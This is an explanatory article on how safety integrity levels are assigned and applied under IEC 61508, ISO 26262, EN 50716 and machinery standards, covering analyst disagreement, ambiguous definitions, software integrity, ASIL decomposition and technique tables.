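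After an overfilled petrol tank led to the explosion at England's Buncefield oil depot in 2005, fuel companies sent LOPA studies to HSE. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 of them. One company estimated 0.95 starting events a year, a 0.04 probability that circumstances would be bad enough to cause a death, and a 0.05 probability that its existing safeguards would all fail. The product is about 0.0019 deaths a year, against a target of 0.000001. To meet the target, a new shut-off function would have to fail on fewer than one demand in 1,900, which is SIL 3.

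The company first proposed improvements with no SIL, and later decided on SIL 2. Chambers and colleagues calculated SIL 3 from the figures, but considered SIL 2 reasonable because some of the company's inputs looked too pessimistic. They may well be right, but the final level then came from a judgement about the inputs rather than from the calculation.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

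Under ISO 26262, analysts combine a malfunction with a driving situation to form a hazardous event, then assign the event classes for severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C). The standard doesn't require a tolerable frequency.

| Class | Severity of injury | Exposure to the situation | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | incredible | controllable in general |
| 1 | light or moderate | less than once a year for most drivers | at least 99% of people can usually avoid harm |
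| 2 | severe, survival probable | a few times a year for most drivers | at least 90% can |
| 3 | life-threatening with survival uncertain, or fatal | once a month or more for an average driver | fewer than 90% can |
| 4 | – | almost every drive | – |

A table in the standard converts each combination to an ASIL. Adding the three class numbers gives the same result: 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower is QM. If any class is zero, the event needs no ASIL. So above QM, changing any one rating by one class changes the ASIL by one level.

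Suppose a car's lane-keeping system wrongly turns the steering wheel on a country road. Two analysts agree that the car could hit oncoming traffic head-on (S3) and that people drive on such roads on almost every trip (E4). The first thinks that fewer than 90% of drivers could keep the car in its lane, which is C3, so the function needs ASIL D. The second thinks that about 95% could, which is C2 and ASIL C. An estimate of 99% would result in C1 and ASIL B.

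The choice of integrity level affects how much testing the supplier has to do. *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) reproduces a table of software unit tests from the 2011 edition of ISO 26262. At ASIL B, the standard highly recommends testing against the requirements and testing interfaces, so a supplier who omits these tests must record why. ASIL C adds a comparison of the code's behaviour with the design model's. ASIL D adds fault injection, in which testers introduce faults on purpose, and tests of how much memory and processor time the program uses. A function rated QM has no ISO 26262 requirements to meet.

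Higher levels also cost more. Malm, Venho-Ahonen and colleagues (2015), in *From risks to requirements*, asked machinery specialists in Finland, Sweden and Norway what it would cost to develop an existing SIL 1 control system into a SIL 2 product. The 61 answers averaged about 80% extra, but were spread fairly evenly from almost nothing to 200%. Khastgir and colleagues warn that the car industry is always under pressure to choose lower ASILs to save money, which can bias the ratings.

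### How far analysts agree

Khastgir and colleagues tested how well 12 practitioners from Europe and North America agreed on ISO 26262 ratings. Eight of them had taken part in the standard's technical committee discussions. The practitioners worked in three groups of four and rated two hazardous events for a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h and no steering wheel or pedals. In the first event the pod runs into a pedestrian or cyclist, and in the second it brakes for no reason. The organisers ran four rounds and reshuffled the groups after the first and third.

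In the first round, no two groups gave the same ASIL for either event. The ratings for the collision ranged from A to C, and those for the braking from QM to B. In the second round, two groups rated the collision ASIL C and the third rated it QM, three levels lower. All three had agreed on a severity of S3, so the difference came entirely from their ratings of exposure and controllability.

Before the third round, the organisers handed out rules for rating severity and controllability, based on factors such as speed, type of obstacle and time to collision. The three groups still gave three different ASILs for each event. In the fourth round they all rated the braking event ASIL A, but their ratings for the collision differed by up to two levels.

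With only three groups and two events, the one case of full agreement could easily be luck. The rules were also a shortened version that left out details such as the direction of the collision, and the groups filled these in with different assumptions. Some entries in the rules look odd. For example, when an obstacle is under six metres and less than a second away and the brakes are strong, a pod travelling below 11 km/h gets C2, while one at 11 to 16 km/h gets C1, which means it is easier to control. The organisers had told participants not to question the rules.

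Malm and colleagues ran a larger comparison for machinery. Analysts rated nine hazards on mobile work machines and nine in a robot cell, using both the ISO 13849-1 risk graph and the method in IEC 62061, another machinery standard, which produced 299 pairs of ratings. The IEC method comes from research described in HSE's *A methodology for the assignment of safety integrity levels (SILs)*. Analysts score frequency of exposure, probability of the event and difficulty of avoiding harm, add the scores, and use a matrix to combine the total with one of four severity levels.

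The analysts disagreed with one another considerably. In one of the work-machine cases, nine chose SIL 3, four SIL 2, three SIL 1, and three no SIL at all. In another, where a tractor loader brakes without warning, 15 of the 19 chose SIL 2, although the standard that supplied the example requires no particular level. The case descriptions were short and the analysts spent only about 40 minutes on all nine cases, so a real project team would probably do better.

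The comparison between methods is more striking because the same people rated the same hazards with both. The methods gave equivalent levels in only 152 of the 299 pairs (51%). The IEC method gave the higher level in 97 pairs and the ISO method in 50. Analysts mostly rated the underlying factors similarly under both, so much of the difference comes from how the methods combine them. In the IEC matrix, the highest severity leads to at least SIL 2 however unlikely the accident is, and analysts chose that severity in about two-thirds of the work-machine ratings. As a result, only 13% of the IEC ratings were SIL 1, compared with 42% under the ISO method. Comparing only the average levels would hide these differences, because the averages were almost identical (1.63 and 1.64).

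The fuel-tank studies show that matching answers can also hide disagreement. Eleven of the 15 recommended SIL 2, but the figures in those studies implied that a new function would have needed a failure probability anywhere from 0.47 to 0.0005. Of the 12 studies that recommended any SIL, only two recommended the one their figures implied. Nine recommended a higher one, and one recommended a lower one. In five of the nine, the figures implied that no SIL was needed. Chambers and colleagues approve of the companies' general caution, given how poor many of the inputs were.

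### Differences that come from the wording

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out that exposure in ISO 26262 can mean either how often a situation occurs or what share of the operating time it takes up. Many drivers reverse out of a parking space on almost every trip, which is E4 by frequency. If reversing takes ten seconds of a half-hour drive, it takes up about 0.6% of the time, which is E2 by duration. For a fault that could kill a child behind the car and that few drivers could control, using frequency gives ASIL D and using duration gives ASIL B. Engineers often use frequency for a fault that is already present when the situation arises, and duration for one that has to occur during it. This usually resolves the ambiguity, provided the analysts have the same kind of fault in mind.

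Controllability becomes unclear when a vehicle has no driver. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) holds that the rating will generally rise to C3 once the car drives itself, because the person inside may be unable to take control. But the standard's definition also covers "other persons potentially at risk", so an analyst could count a pedestrian's ability to jump out of the way. Khastgir and colleagues' rules for the pod base the rating largely on how well the vehicle itself can stop, and some combinations are rated C0, which needs no ASIL. Experts who interpret controllability so differently can't be expected to agree on the rating.

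Risk targets cause similar trouble under IEC 61508. Most of the fuel-tank studies used a target of one death in a million years for "all risks", and Chambers and colleagues could not tell which risks that covered. If it covers every risk that a worker faces on a site with ten equal hazards, each hazard can be allotted only a tenth of the target. The required risk reduction is then ten times larger, or one SIL higher, than if the target applies to a single tank.

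The description of the hazard also matters. Malm and colleagues found that when a case description was easier to read, more analysts using the ISO method reached the standard's own answer. The correlation was high, at 0.90 for the work machines and 0.69 for the robot cell, but each figure is based on only nine cases. The IEC method showed no such relationship.

Such problems are old and widespread. In *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, Redmill complained that standards derive SILs in different ways and that none explains the idea satisfactorily. In *A Structured Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment Method for Automotive Systems*, Beckers, Holling and colleagues name ambiguity as one reason companies struggled to adopt ISO 26262.

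### Differences that come from missing data

Two analysts may read a clause the same way and still disagree because neither knows the number needed to apply it. The boundaries for controllability are precise, at 90% and 99% of people able to control the fault, but showing which side a design falls on takes a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of drivers can control a fault, a supplier would need to test 29 randomly chosen drivers and have all of them succeed. Showing the same for 99% would take 299 drivers, again with no failures.

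*Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016), a study for the US road-safety agency, adds that such tests should use the actual design of the warnings and controls, which usually doesn't exist yet when the team sets the ASIL. Exposure figures from older cars may also not apply to a new system, and people are poor at estimating the likelihood of rare events.

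The fuel-tank studies had the same problem. Their estimates of the chance that spilled fuel would ignite ranged from 0.03 to 0.9. Some of that variation reflects real differences between sites and fuels, but many studies took values from tables in IEC 61511 without showing that those values suited the site. A common value was a 0.1 probability that an operator would fail to respond to an alarm. An operator who is also talking to a ship and watching three other tanks may fail more often.

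### Differences that come from dividing up the hazard

Analysts also have to decide how finely to divide driving situations. Suppose a fault could kill, few drivers could control it (S3 and C3), and it is dangerous on any wet road. If people spend 15% of their driving time on wet roads, exposure is E4 and the ASIL is D. A second analyst divides this into wet bends, wet straights and wet junctions, each taking 5% of driving time. Each situation is then E3 and the ASIL is C, even though the car and the driving conditions are the same.

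ISO 26262 requires suppliers to make sure that the level of detail in their list of driving situations doesn't lower the ASIL inappropriately. But it doesn't define "inappropriately", so the assessor has to judge whether wet bends should have their own entry. The safest check is to combine the situations that have the same severity and controllability and see whether the ASIL rises.

In an example from Van Eikema Hommes, a driver leaves a motorway by a tightly curved exit with adaptive cruise control still on, and the car may hit the one ahead because the radar can't detect it round the bend. The examples in the standard's annex give ratings of S3, E2 and C0 or C1, so a potentially fatal crash is rated QM. The final ASIL has to follow the worst situation, so another situation may still raise it, but only if someone has thought to list that situation.

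Analysts' assumptions about the hazard's surroundings have a similar effect. In one of the machinery cases, a loader loses its steering. The standard that supplied the case calls for the equivalent of SIL 3, but the analysts' average was below SIL 2. Malm and colleagues note that the description didn't mention road traffic, and a machine in traffic is much more dangerous than one in an empty yard.

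In LOPA, the division happens among the causes. Some of the fuel-tank studies split a human error into several steps and multiplied the probabilities as if the steps were independent. If an operator has three chances to notice the wrong valve and misses each with probability 0.1, the calculation gives 0.001. But someone who misread the delivery note will probably miss it all three times, so the true figure could be close to 0.1, a difference of two SILs.

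### Bringing ratings closer together

Tighter class definitions are the most direct remedy. Khastgir and colleagues plan to add rules for exposure, which they had left out because they expected everyone to choose E4. But for the collision, exposure varied more than either of the other ratings. Malm and colleagues tried changing some cells of the IEC 62061 matrix, which raised the share of SIL 1 results from 13% to 43%, almost the same as under the ISO method. This makes the two methods agree but doesn't prove either right. The change has some independent support, because the standards that supplied the nine work-machine cases put five of them at the equivalent of SIL 1.

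Analysts can look up ratings in a catalogue instead of estimating each one from scratch. The German car industry association, VDA, publishes one with exposure classes for common driving situations, based on collected statistics. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) warns that even with such data, ratings vary between analysts and when one analyst repeats the work, and recommends choosing the more pessimistic class. Analysts must also still rate situations that aren't in the catalogue and decide how finely to divide those that are.

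Kugler Maag, a consultancy, says that the results depend on who does the analysis, and that ISO 26262 already requires independent review to prevent misinterpretation and cheating. *SAFARI* (2026), a set of industrial hazard analyses for testing language models, had a more thorough procedure. Its annotators first trained together on the class definitions and difficult cases. Two engineers then reviewed each item separately, and an adjudication step followed. A final check confirmed that each ASIL matched its three ratings, which catches mistakes in using the table but not a poor choice of class.

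Independent ratings made before any discussion are probably the most useful part of this, because they reveal differences that a meeting might hide. Khastgir and colleagues consider two full independent analyses too expensive for the car industry. A supplier could still do two analyses for the few hazards where a difference of one class would change the ASIL and a lot of work depends on the result.

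Van Eikema Hommes suggests the more drastic approach of rating by severity alone when good data on exposure and controllability are missing. In ISO 26262, this would mean always assuming E4 and C3, so every potentially fatal hazard would be rated ASIL D. Analysts would have much less to argue about, and aviation already sets software levels by severity. But this approach could be expensive, and the rating would no longer distinguish a fault that endangers people on every drive from one that endangers them once a year.

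It takes less work to change each uncertain input in turn and see whether the level changes. Only one of the 15 fuel-tank studies included such a sensitivity analysis, and it varied just one input. For the lane-keeping fault, the analysis would show that the ASIL depends on whether 85% or 95% of drivers can hold the wheel, and the supplier could then spend its testing budget on finding out which figure is right.

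## Applying an integrity level to software

The hardware and software that carry out a function inherit the level analysts gave it, as Favaro and Piovesan explain in *Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition* (2011). For hardware, the inherited level has a fairly clear meaning, because an engineer can compare a relay's failure rate with the limit for SIL 2. For software, the standards support three readings of the level: a maximum failure rate, a list of required techniques, or a measure of how much depends on the program.

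### One failure, three verdicts

Suppose analysts have rated a train's door-locking function SIL 2, and the supplier has used every technique that EN 50716 requires for its software. In 6,000 hours of trials, the software once unlocks the doors of a moving train. The programmers find and correct the fault. The assessor must then decide whether the software conforms at SIL 2.

If SIL 2 is a failure rate, the supplier will have difficulty showing that the software conforms. One dangerous failure in 6,000 hours is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, more than a hundred times the SIL 2 limit, and the corrected version has no operating record yet. If SIL 2 is a list of techniques, the software can still conform, provided the supplier handled the failure as the standard requires. If SIL 2 only measures criticality, it indicates how seriously to take the fault, but the assessor needs another rule to decide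 whether the software conforms.

Published work also interprets integrity levels differently. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists approximate hourly failure rates for both SILs and ASILs. Assigning such rates to ASILs is risky because analysts set ASILs without a tolerable accident frequency. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) treats the level mainly as a guide to how rigorous development must be, and notes that only some standards also equate it with a range of failure rates. Favaro and Piovesan describe an ASIL as expressing how critical a function is.

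### What the definitions support

EN 50716 defines integrity levels separately for functions and software. A "safety integrity level" is one of several discrete levels for specifying the safety integrity requirements of safety-related functions. A "software integrity level" is a "classification which determines the techniques and measures" that a supplier must apply to software. Judging by this wording, CENELEC chose to define the software level by the techniques it requires.

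The separation isn't complete, though. A note lists the software integrity levels as Basic Integrity and "the safety integrity levels 1 to 4", so "SIL 2" can refer to either concept. Clause 4.3 bases the software's level on the system's SIL and on the risk of using the software in the system, so the level still depends on criticality. CENELEC's companion standard, EN 50126-2, contains the failure rates and a subclause entitled "Prevention of misuse of SILs".

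The definitions in IEC 61508 are hard to reconcile with its requirements. The standard defines safety integrity as the "probability" that a system satisfactorily performs its safety functions, and software safety integrity as the part of this that concerns dangerous failures caused by software. Software safety integrity should therefore presumably be a number too. But Ladkin and Littlewood point out in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015) that the standard recommends development methods and never requires a supplier to demonstrate the software's reliability.

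Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, belongs to the team that maintains IEC 61508, yet he needed a few hours to work out from the text what a software safety requirement is. In *Software Safety Requirements according to IEC 61508* (2016), he concluded that it is a given reliability in carrying out safety functions, expressed to a given confidence.

EN 50128 gives no method for estimating the probability of software failure, so some railway projects have used the worst rate in the SIL band as the software's failure rate in their calculations. *Safety Intergrity within Engineering Safety Management* (2022), an industry guide by Abbott Risk Consulting, says that engineers should use the SIL table only to derive a level from a tolerable hazard rate, never to derive a failure rate from a level. The guide calls the projects' practice unsupported by the standard but not unreasonable,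 as long as test results support it.

Other projects enter a software failure probability of zero, so that the calculation covers only the remaining causes. This can badly understate the risk when the software guards against a hardware fault. Suppose a door can open while the vehicle is moving only if a lock breaks and the monitoring software fails to detect the break. Multiplying the lock's failure rate by zero gives a hazard rate of zero, even though locks break and the software may have faults. Abbott Risk Consulting warns about this kind of case.

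### Ladkin's argument for an inherited number

Ladkin argues that software has a numerical target even if nobody writes one down. Ladkin (2013), in *IEC 61508 Case Study*, works through an imaginary example in which drones guard a plant that stores dangerous biological material. Each drone has three radio altimeters, and software takes the majority reading. If the result is that the ground is near, the flight system closes the throttles for landing. The argument runs as follows:

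1. The system has a maximum tolerable rate of accidents. The drones will fly 200,000 hours over 20 years, and the neighbours want it to be more likely than not that none crashes on them. Ladkin sets the limit at 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per hour, which is an average of half a crash over the 20 years.
2. A crash can have several causes, and their rates add up. No single cause can therefore be allowed a higher rate than the limit.
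3. The voting software can be such a cause. If a broken altimeter reads zero and the software believes it over the other two, the drone descends into a built-up area.
4. The rate at which this situation arises can be estimated. From what airline pilots report, Ladkin puts altimeter failures at about 10⁻⁵ per hour, or 3 × 10⁻⁵ for three altimeters.
5. The software may therefore choose wrongly in at most one disagreement in 12, since 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ divided by 3 × 10⁻⁵ is about 0.083.

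(Ladkin's own figures for the software are stricter. The supplier first needs 96% correct decisions and later 99%, and the reader has to work out why.)

The voting software matters only when an altimeter fails. If a function depends on its software all the time and nothing else would catch a mistake, step 4 no longer applies and the software's own dangerous failure rate must stay below the limit. Ladkin accepts that there are exceptions, such as a separate mechanical lock that keeps the doors shut whatever the software does.

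The usual reply is that software has no failure rate because its faults are systematic. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* says more cautiously that measuring the probability of failure directly isn't feasible. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Concepts and Requirements*, likewise present the numerical SIL bands as applying to random hardware failures.

The reply is right about measurement but doesn't refute the argument. A faulty program fails every time certain inputs arrive, and those inputs arrive with some frequency. If the door software fails whenever a sensor restarts within the same tenth of a second as a station stop, and this happens about once in 40,000 hours, the software fails at a rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour on that railway. The rate would be higher on a line with more stops. Because the rate depends on how the software is used, a supplier selling the same program to ten railways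 can't quote one figure for all of them.

Ladkin (2013), in *IEC 61508 Weaknesses and Anomalies*, also agrees that the higher targets are out of reach, holding that even the best methods can show only the SIL 1 failure rate. Showing SIL 2 to SIL 4 would mean proving the software perfect, which is feasible only for simple programs. Both sides therefore accept that nobody can measure a SIL 3 failure rate for complex software before it enters service, but they disagree about whether a standard may then require techniques without setting a target failure rate.

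Peter Bishop, of the safety consultancy Adelard, offered a different answer in *Software Safety Requirements according to IEC 61508* (2016), posted to the same mailing list as Ladkin's 2016 note. He argues that the software's initial failure rate may matter little to a system's long-term safety. Even a rate of 10⁻³ might be acceptable if the system has a fallback that prevents disaster, the software has few dangerous faults, and engineers usually fix the faults they find. The argument suits a large fleet whose failures are reported and survivable. It is less useful to an assessor who must decide before the system enters service and has only the supplier's word that dangerous faults are few.

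### How the dispute would look in court

In Ladkin's story, the plant owner gives the regulator evidence that experienced people developed the voting software in SPARK, a programming language designed for proving properties of code. The regulator wants to know the chance of a crash and refuses to approve the system under IEC 61508 without that figure. The owner sues, and Ladkin asks the reader to be the judge.

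The owner seems to have the better case on conformance alone, because the standard does not require a demonstration of the software's reliability. The regulator's strongest argument is a duty of care to the public, but as the owner says, that is separate from whether the system conforms.

The owner then makes a weaker argument. The software only has to be right 99 times in 100, which she says is a looser target than SIL 1, so IEC 61508 requires no justification. Her arithmetic looks wrong, because the altimeters would disagree only about once every 3.3 years. That makes this a low-demand function, for which one failure in 100 demands is at the strict end of the SIL 1 band.

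Later, a drone lands on a house because its software used a faulty altimeter's reading over conflicting data. The regulator, who had accepted a figure of 98%, says the system never conformed because the figure was too low. The owner replies that she gave the figure only because the regulator had asked for it. A supplier who gives a number can therefore be worse off than one who only lists techniques, which may help explain why Ladkin and Littlewood know of very few cases where anyone has demonstrated the number adequately.

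### Whether the level should decide the methods

In *IEC 61508 Weaknesses and Anomalies*, Ladkin also argues that the technique tables are misleading because they demand more rigour as the SIL rises. In Ladkin's view, methods known to produce good software are best practice at every level, including for software with no SIL.

EN 50716 gives him some support, since SIL 1 and 2 share one list of required techniques and SIL 3 and 4 share another, although the tolerable failure rate drops by a factor of ten at each level. If a software integrity level is a classification that determines techniques, SIL 3 and SIL 4 are the same class. Abbott Risk Consulting suggests that projects set criteria for how thoroughly a team must apply the techniques and check the results, especially for these pairs. Two projects could then draw the line between SIL 3 and SIL 4 differently.

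The complaint is less convincing for levels that are far apart. Few people would insist on mathematical proof for software that controls a cabin reading light, and a supplier with a limited budget has to choose where to spend it. Ladkin doesn't want to abolish SILs. He thinks they are too entrenched to remove, and that removing them might even do harm, because engineers need some indication of how critical each component is.

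If suppliers used levels only in that way, an assessor would have no table to consult and would have to judge whether the methods were good enough for the risk. That would probably lead to better discussions and more disagreements.

### The boundary below SIL 1

The lowest boundary between integrity levels determines whether a safety standard's development requirements apply. Railway suppliers used to call the class below SIL 1 "SIL 0". According to Abbott Risk Consulting, EN 50126 and EN 50129 used the term for functions that were not safety-related, while EN 50128 used it for a defined safety level below SIL 1.

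A lamp in a train driver's cab might show whether the doors are closed. A separate interlock stops the train from moving while they are open, so the lamp matters only if the interlock fails. An analyst might rate the lamp SIL 0 to mean that it has a small safety role, while a software team that knows the term from EN 50129 takes it to mean no safety role and writes the program like any other commercial software. Fusani lists a real case in which differing interpretations led suppliers to treat safety-related software as merely quality-related. German railway engineers had enough trouble with the term that a document from the technical publisher VDE Verlag opens with a chapter on SIL 0 and the room for interpretation in the 2001 edition of EN 50128.

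In a 2020 amendment to EN 50128, CENELEC replaced every "SIL 0" with "Basic Integrity" and reworded clause 4.4 to require that software for functions with "a safety impact below SIL 1" meet at least the Basic Integrity requirements. A note allowed suppliers to use the same requirements for software that wasn't safety-related.

Clause 4.4 of EN 50716 keeps the rule and also requires a quality assurance process for the software of functions with no safety role. The supplier can apply the Basic Integrity requirements, follow ISO/IEC/IEEE 90003 (guidance on quality management for software), or use "alternative codes of practice". The clause has no criterion for an acceptable code of practice, so a supplier could offer its own in-house manual.

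This settles what the label means, but someone still has to decide which functions have a safety impact. A note in EN 50716 helps by calling software safety-related if the system's safety argument uses at least one of the software's properties. The lamp isn't safety-related if the argument relies on the interlock alone, but it needs at least Basic Integrity if the argument also relies on the driver seeing the lamp when the interlock fails. However, the people who write the argument can remove the lamp from it, even though the driver will still look at the lamp.

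EN 50716 doesn't require a software assessor at Basic Integrity, so an outsider may never examine the choice of that level at the software stage. Clause 4.3 does require someone to decide and assess the integrity level for the whole system, but an error made then may carry over to the software.

Basic Integrity also covers a wide range. Abbott Risk Consulting describes it as the class for safety-related systems with a tolerable failure rate above 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in 11 years. The same class includes a function that is allowed to fail dangerously every six weeks. Clause 4.4 uses the words "at least", so a customer can ask for more near the top of the range, but the clause doesn't specify when a supplier should offer it.

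The old meaning is also still in use. LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, describes Basic Integrity as the new name for systems or functions that need no safety measures beyond standard operational controls. A supplier who relied on that description could make the same mistake with the cab lamp.

The simplest way to avoid arguing over classification is to apply the Basic Integrity requirements to all software below SIL 1. Clause 4.4 permits this, and for a small program it may take less work than reaching agreement.

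Under ISO 26262, a function whose hazardous events are all rated QM needs only the company's normal quality management, even if one of those events could kill someone, as in the motorway-exit example. In a train, a function with a comparably small risk would have to meet the Basic Integrity requirements. An engineer who moves from cars to trains and treats Basic Integrity as equivalent to QM will therefore do too little.

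### Software of different levels in one system

A train computer might run the SIL 2 door software alongside passenger announcement software that has no safety role. A fault in the announcement software could overwrite the memory cell that records whether the doors are locked, however carefully the door software was developed.

Ladkin and Littlewood explain that under IEC 61508, software that can't be sufficiently separated from a safety function takes on that function's SIL. The level applies to the smallest unit that the supplier can show to be modular. If the supplier can't show that the announcement software is separate from a SIL 2 function, it has to develop that software to SIL 2 as well.

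EN 50716 mentions different levels for "well-separated" parts in a note to clause 4.1, and refers readers to EN 50126-2 for the separation. How much separation is enough depends on the design. Abbott Risk Consulting reports that engineers have successfully justified running software of different SILs on one processor, although it finds no support for the practice in EN 50126. They can use memory protection, in which the processor blocks a program from writing outside its own area of memory, or analyse the code to show that it never does so. This work can cost more than adding a second processor.

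Separation is especially useful when part of a system needs a large commercial operating system. A railway control centre may need Windows or Linux for data analysis, and developing all of that software to a SIL would be impractical. Abbott Risk Consulting recommends moving the few safety functions, such as an emergency command to set signals to danger, into a separate part of the design.

### Splitting a requirement between two elements

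ISO 26262 also lets a supplier lower the level of individual parts by making them redundant. As *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) describes ASIL decomposition, the supplier replaces one safety requirement with two, each of which can achieve the safety goal on its own, and assigns them to sufficiently independent elements. These elements may have lower ASILs than the original requirement.

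The levels in each permitted pair add up to the original if QM counts as 0 and ASIL A to D count as 1 to 4. ASIL D can become B and B, C and A, or D and QM. Engineers write the original level in brackets, so a part marked B(D) is developed to ASIL B but comes from an ASIL D requirement. The original level still matters because the supplier must integrate the parts at that level. In FS Micro's *Article #56*, an engineer who has split an ASIL B requirement into QM(B) and B(B) asks whether meeting this integration rule is enough, or whether the QM part needs its own safety mechanism.

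The justification for treating two pieces of ASIL B work as equal to one piece of ASIL D work depends on what a level means. If a level is a failure rate, the justification is the same as for hardware, where two independent parts rarely fail together. If it is a list of techniques, the equivalence is only a convention, because two teams that both skip fault injection still haven't done any. The convention is sensible if the teams make different mistakes, so it depends on their work being independent.

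exida's *ISO 26262 Independence and Related Terms* notes that people find two related concepts in the standard confusing, freedom from interference and independence. Freedom from interference means that a failure in one element can't spread to another. Independence also requires that no common cause can make both fail. Freedom from interference is enough for software of different integrity levels to share a computer, but decomposition needs independence.

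The lane-keeping system described earlier has an ASIL D requirement not to turn the steering wheel wrongly. The supplier splits the requirement between a controller, which limits the steering force it applies, and a monitor, which cuts the motor's power if the force is too high. Both run on one chip and use the same small library to read the force sensor. The supplier plans to develop everything to ASIL B, and shows that memory protection keeps the controller and monitor from corrupting each other.

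The assessor accepts the memory protection but asks about the library. If the library reports half the real force to both the controller and the monitor, the controller will push too hard and the monitor will not detect the error. The supplier has shown freedom from interference but not independence. Under the rule that *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* describes, both requirements then go back to the original ASIL.

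| Part | Supplier's plan | Assessor's finding | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | B(D) | D | B(D) |
| Monitor | B(D) | D | B(D) |
| Shared sensor library | B(D) | D | D |

Under the assessor's finding, the supplier has to redo both programs with the extra tests for ASIL D, including fault injection. Under the compromise, only the library is raised to ASIL D, on the grounds that it is the only code whose failure would defeat both programs. Some assessors would accept this. A stricter one would ask for a second sensor, because a broken sensor could still give both programs wrong data. Another might add that the same person wrote both specifications and could have made the same mistake twice.

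The wording of the standard doesn't settle whether the supplier or the assessor is right, because it sets no threshold for "sufficient". Part 9 of the ISO standard requires an analysis of dependent failures, but the framework for identifying them and the example architectures are in informative annexes. The supplier can follow the framework, find no unacceptable common cause and still be challenged by an assessor who looked further.

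Railway guidance is more specific about independence. An older CENELEC report on allocating integrity requirements considers physical, functional and process independence separately. Abbott Risk Consulting lists combinations that engineers generally accept, such as two SIL 3 functions that together achieve SIL 4. The two functions must be physically separate and use different design principles, and the voter or other device that combines their results must be SIL 4. The lane-keeping design would fail the requirement for physical separation because both programs run on one chip. Engineers are also not allowed to apply the rule repeatedly to build a SIL 4 system from many SIL 1 parts.

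## Choosing development techniques and justifying the choice

Engineers may disagree about what an integrity level means for software, but in practice it mainly determines which column the supplier uses in a set of technique tables. Each row of a table names a development technique, and each column shows how strongly the committee recommends it at one level. The supplier selects techniques, records the selection in a plan, and later shows that it applied them. The tables leave much to judgement, including how thoroughly to apply a technique and what may replace it.

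### How the tables rank techniques

Annex A of EN 50716 contains 18 tables. Here is a row from the one on analysing and testing software components, with SIL 1 and 2 merged into one column and SIL 3 and 4 into another:

| Technique | Described in | Basic Integrity | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | D.29 | - | R | HR |

Formal proof (D.29 in Annex D) demonstrates mathematically that a program meets its specification. CENELEC makes no recommendation for or against it at Basic Integrity (shown by a dash), recommends it at SIL 1 and 2 (R), and highly recommends it at SIL 3 and 4 (HR). Some techniques are mandatory (M), such as running the component on test inputs at SIL 3 and 4, and some are not recommended (NR), such as machine learning from SIL 1 upwards. A supplier can still use an NR technique if it records why.

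The other two standards have similar scales.

| Strength | EN 50716 | IEC 61508-3 | ISO 26262-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | M | none | none |
| Highly recommended | HR | HR | ++ |
| Recommended | R | R | + |
| No recommendation either way | - | - | o |
| Not recommended | NR | NR | none |

The railway and automotive symbols correspond more closely than the duties they impose. A railway supplier can skip an R technique without giving a reason. In ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the effect of a + depends on how the table numbers its rows. Rows numbered 1, 2, 3 are "consecutive" entries, and all the methods marked ++ or + apply. The supplier may replace one with an unlisted method if it explains why the replacement complies with the requirement. It may also omit some if it can explain how it meets the requirement without them, and it need not justify each omission separately.

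Rows numbered 2a, 2b, 2c are "alternative" entries. The supplier chooses an appropriate combination, should prefer the higher-ranked methods, and must give a rationale even if it picks only one method. According to a note, a rationale "based on the methods listed in the table is sufficient". This could mean that choosing from the table is reason enough, or that the supplier must still explain why those methods suit its software.

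IEC 61508-3 has no mandatory techniques. *Is It Necessary To Choose Techniques And Measures…* (2025), a help page from the automation company Omron, explains that a supplier must consider which techniques suit its particular problems, which may include some outside the standard's tables. A supplier that omits a highly recommended (HR) technique or uses a not recommended (NR) one should record the reason during safety planning and agree it with the assessor.

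Omron counts both annexes of tables in part 3 as normative. According to IEC, however, only Annex A is normative, and Annex B, which holds the more detailed tables, is informative. A supplier who follows Omron will justify omissions from Annex B even though a strict reader of the standard wouldn't require it.

### Clauses 4.6 to 4.9 of EN 50716

Where a requirement in the railway standard is qualified by the phrase "to the extent required by the software integrity level", clause 4.6 requires the supplier to use a range of techniques to satisfy it. Clause 4.7 requires the supplier to use the tables in Annex A to help select these techniques, and to document the selection in the Software Quality Assurance Plan or a document that the plan refers to.

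Clause 4.8 requires a supplier that doesn't use a highly recommended (HR) technique to record its rationale for using alternatives, unless it has adopted one of the "approved combinations" listed under the table. In either case, the supplier must show that it applied the selected techniques correctly. If a technique appears in none of the tables, clause 4.9 requires the supplier to justify its effectiveness and suitability for meeting both the particular requirement and the overall objective of the subclause.

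Approved combinations can excuse a lot. At SIL 3, the table on software architecture has one mandatory technique and ten HR techniques. One approved combination consists of the following:

- defensive programming, in which the code checks its own data for impossible values
- diverse programming, in which developers write two or more different versions of a program
- fully defined interfaces (the mandatory technique)
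- a structured methodology
- one further technique from a list of four, such as error-detecting codes

A supplier who adopts this combination can leave out six HR techniques without explaining why. Under Annex A, the assessor "shall accept" the choice and check only that the supplier applied the techniques correctly. The table lists nine such combinations at SIL 3, so suppliers have some choice without having to justify it.

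Annex A is much less definite about techniques outside the approved combinations. If the supplier uses a different set that "can be justified", the assessor "may find this acceptable". Neither Annex A nor clause 4.8 contains a test for whether a justification is good enough. Clause 4.9 does, but only for techniques outside the tables. A supplier that replaces an HR technique with an unlisted method therefore has to show that the method is effective, while one that uses a technique a table merely recommends only has to detail and record a rationale. A careful assessor would probably apply the same test to both, but the wording doesn't require it.

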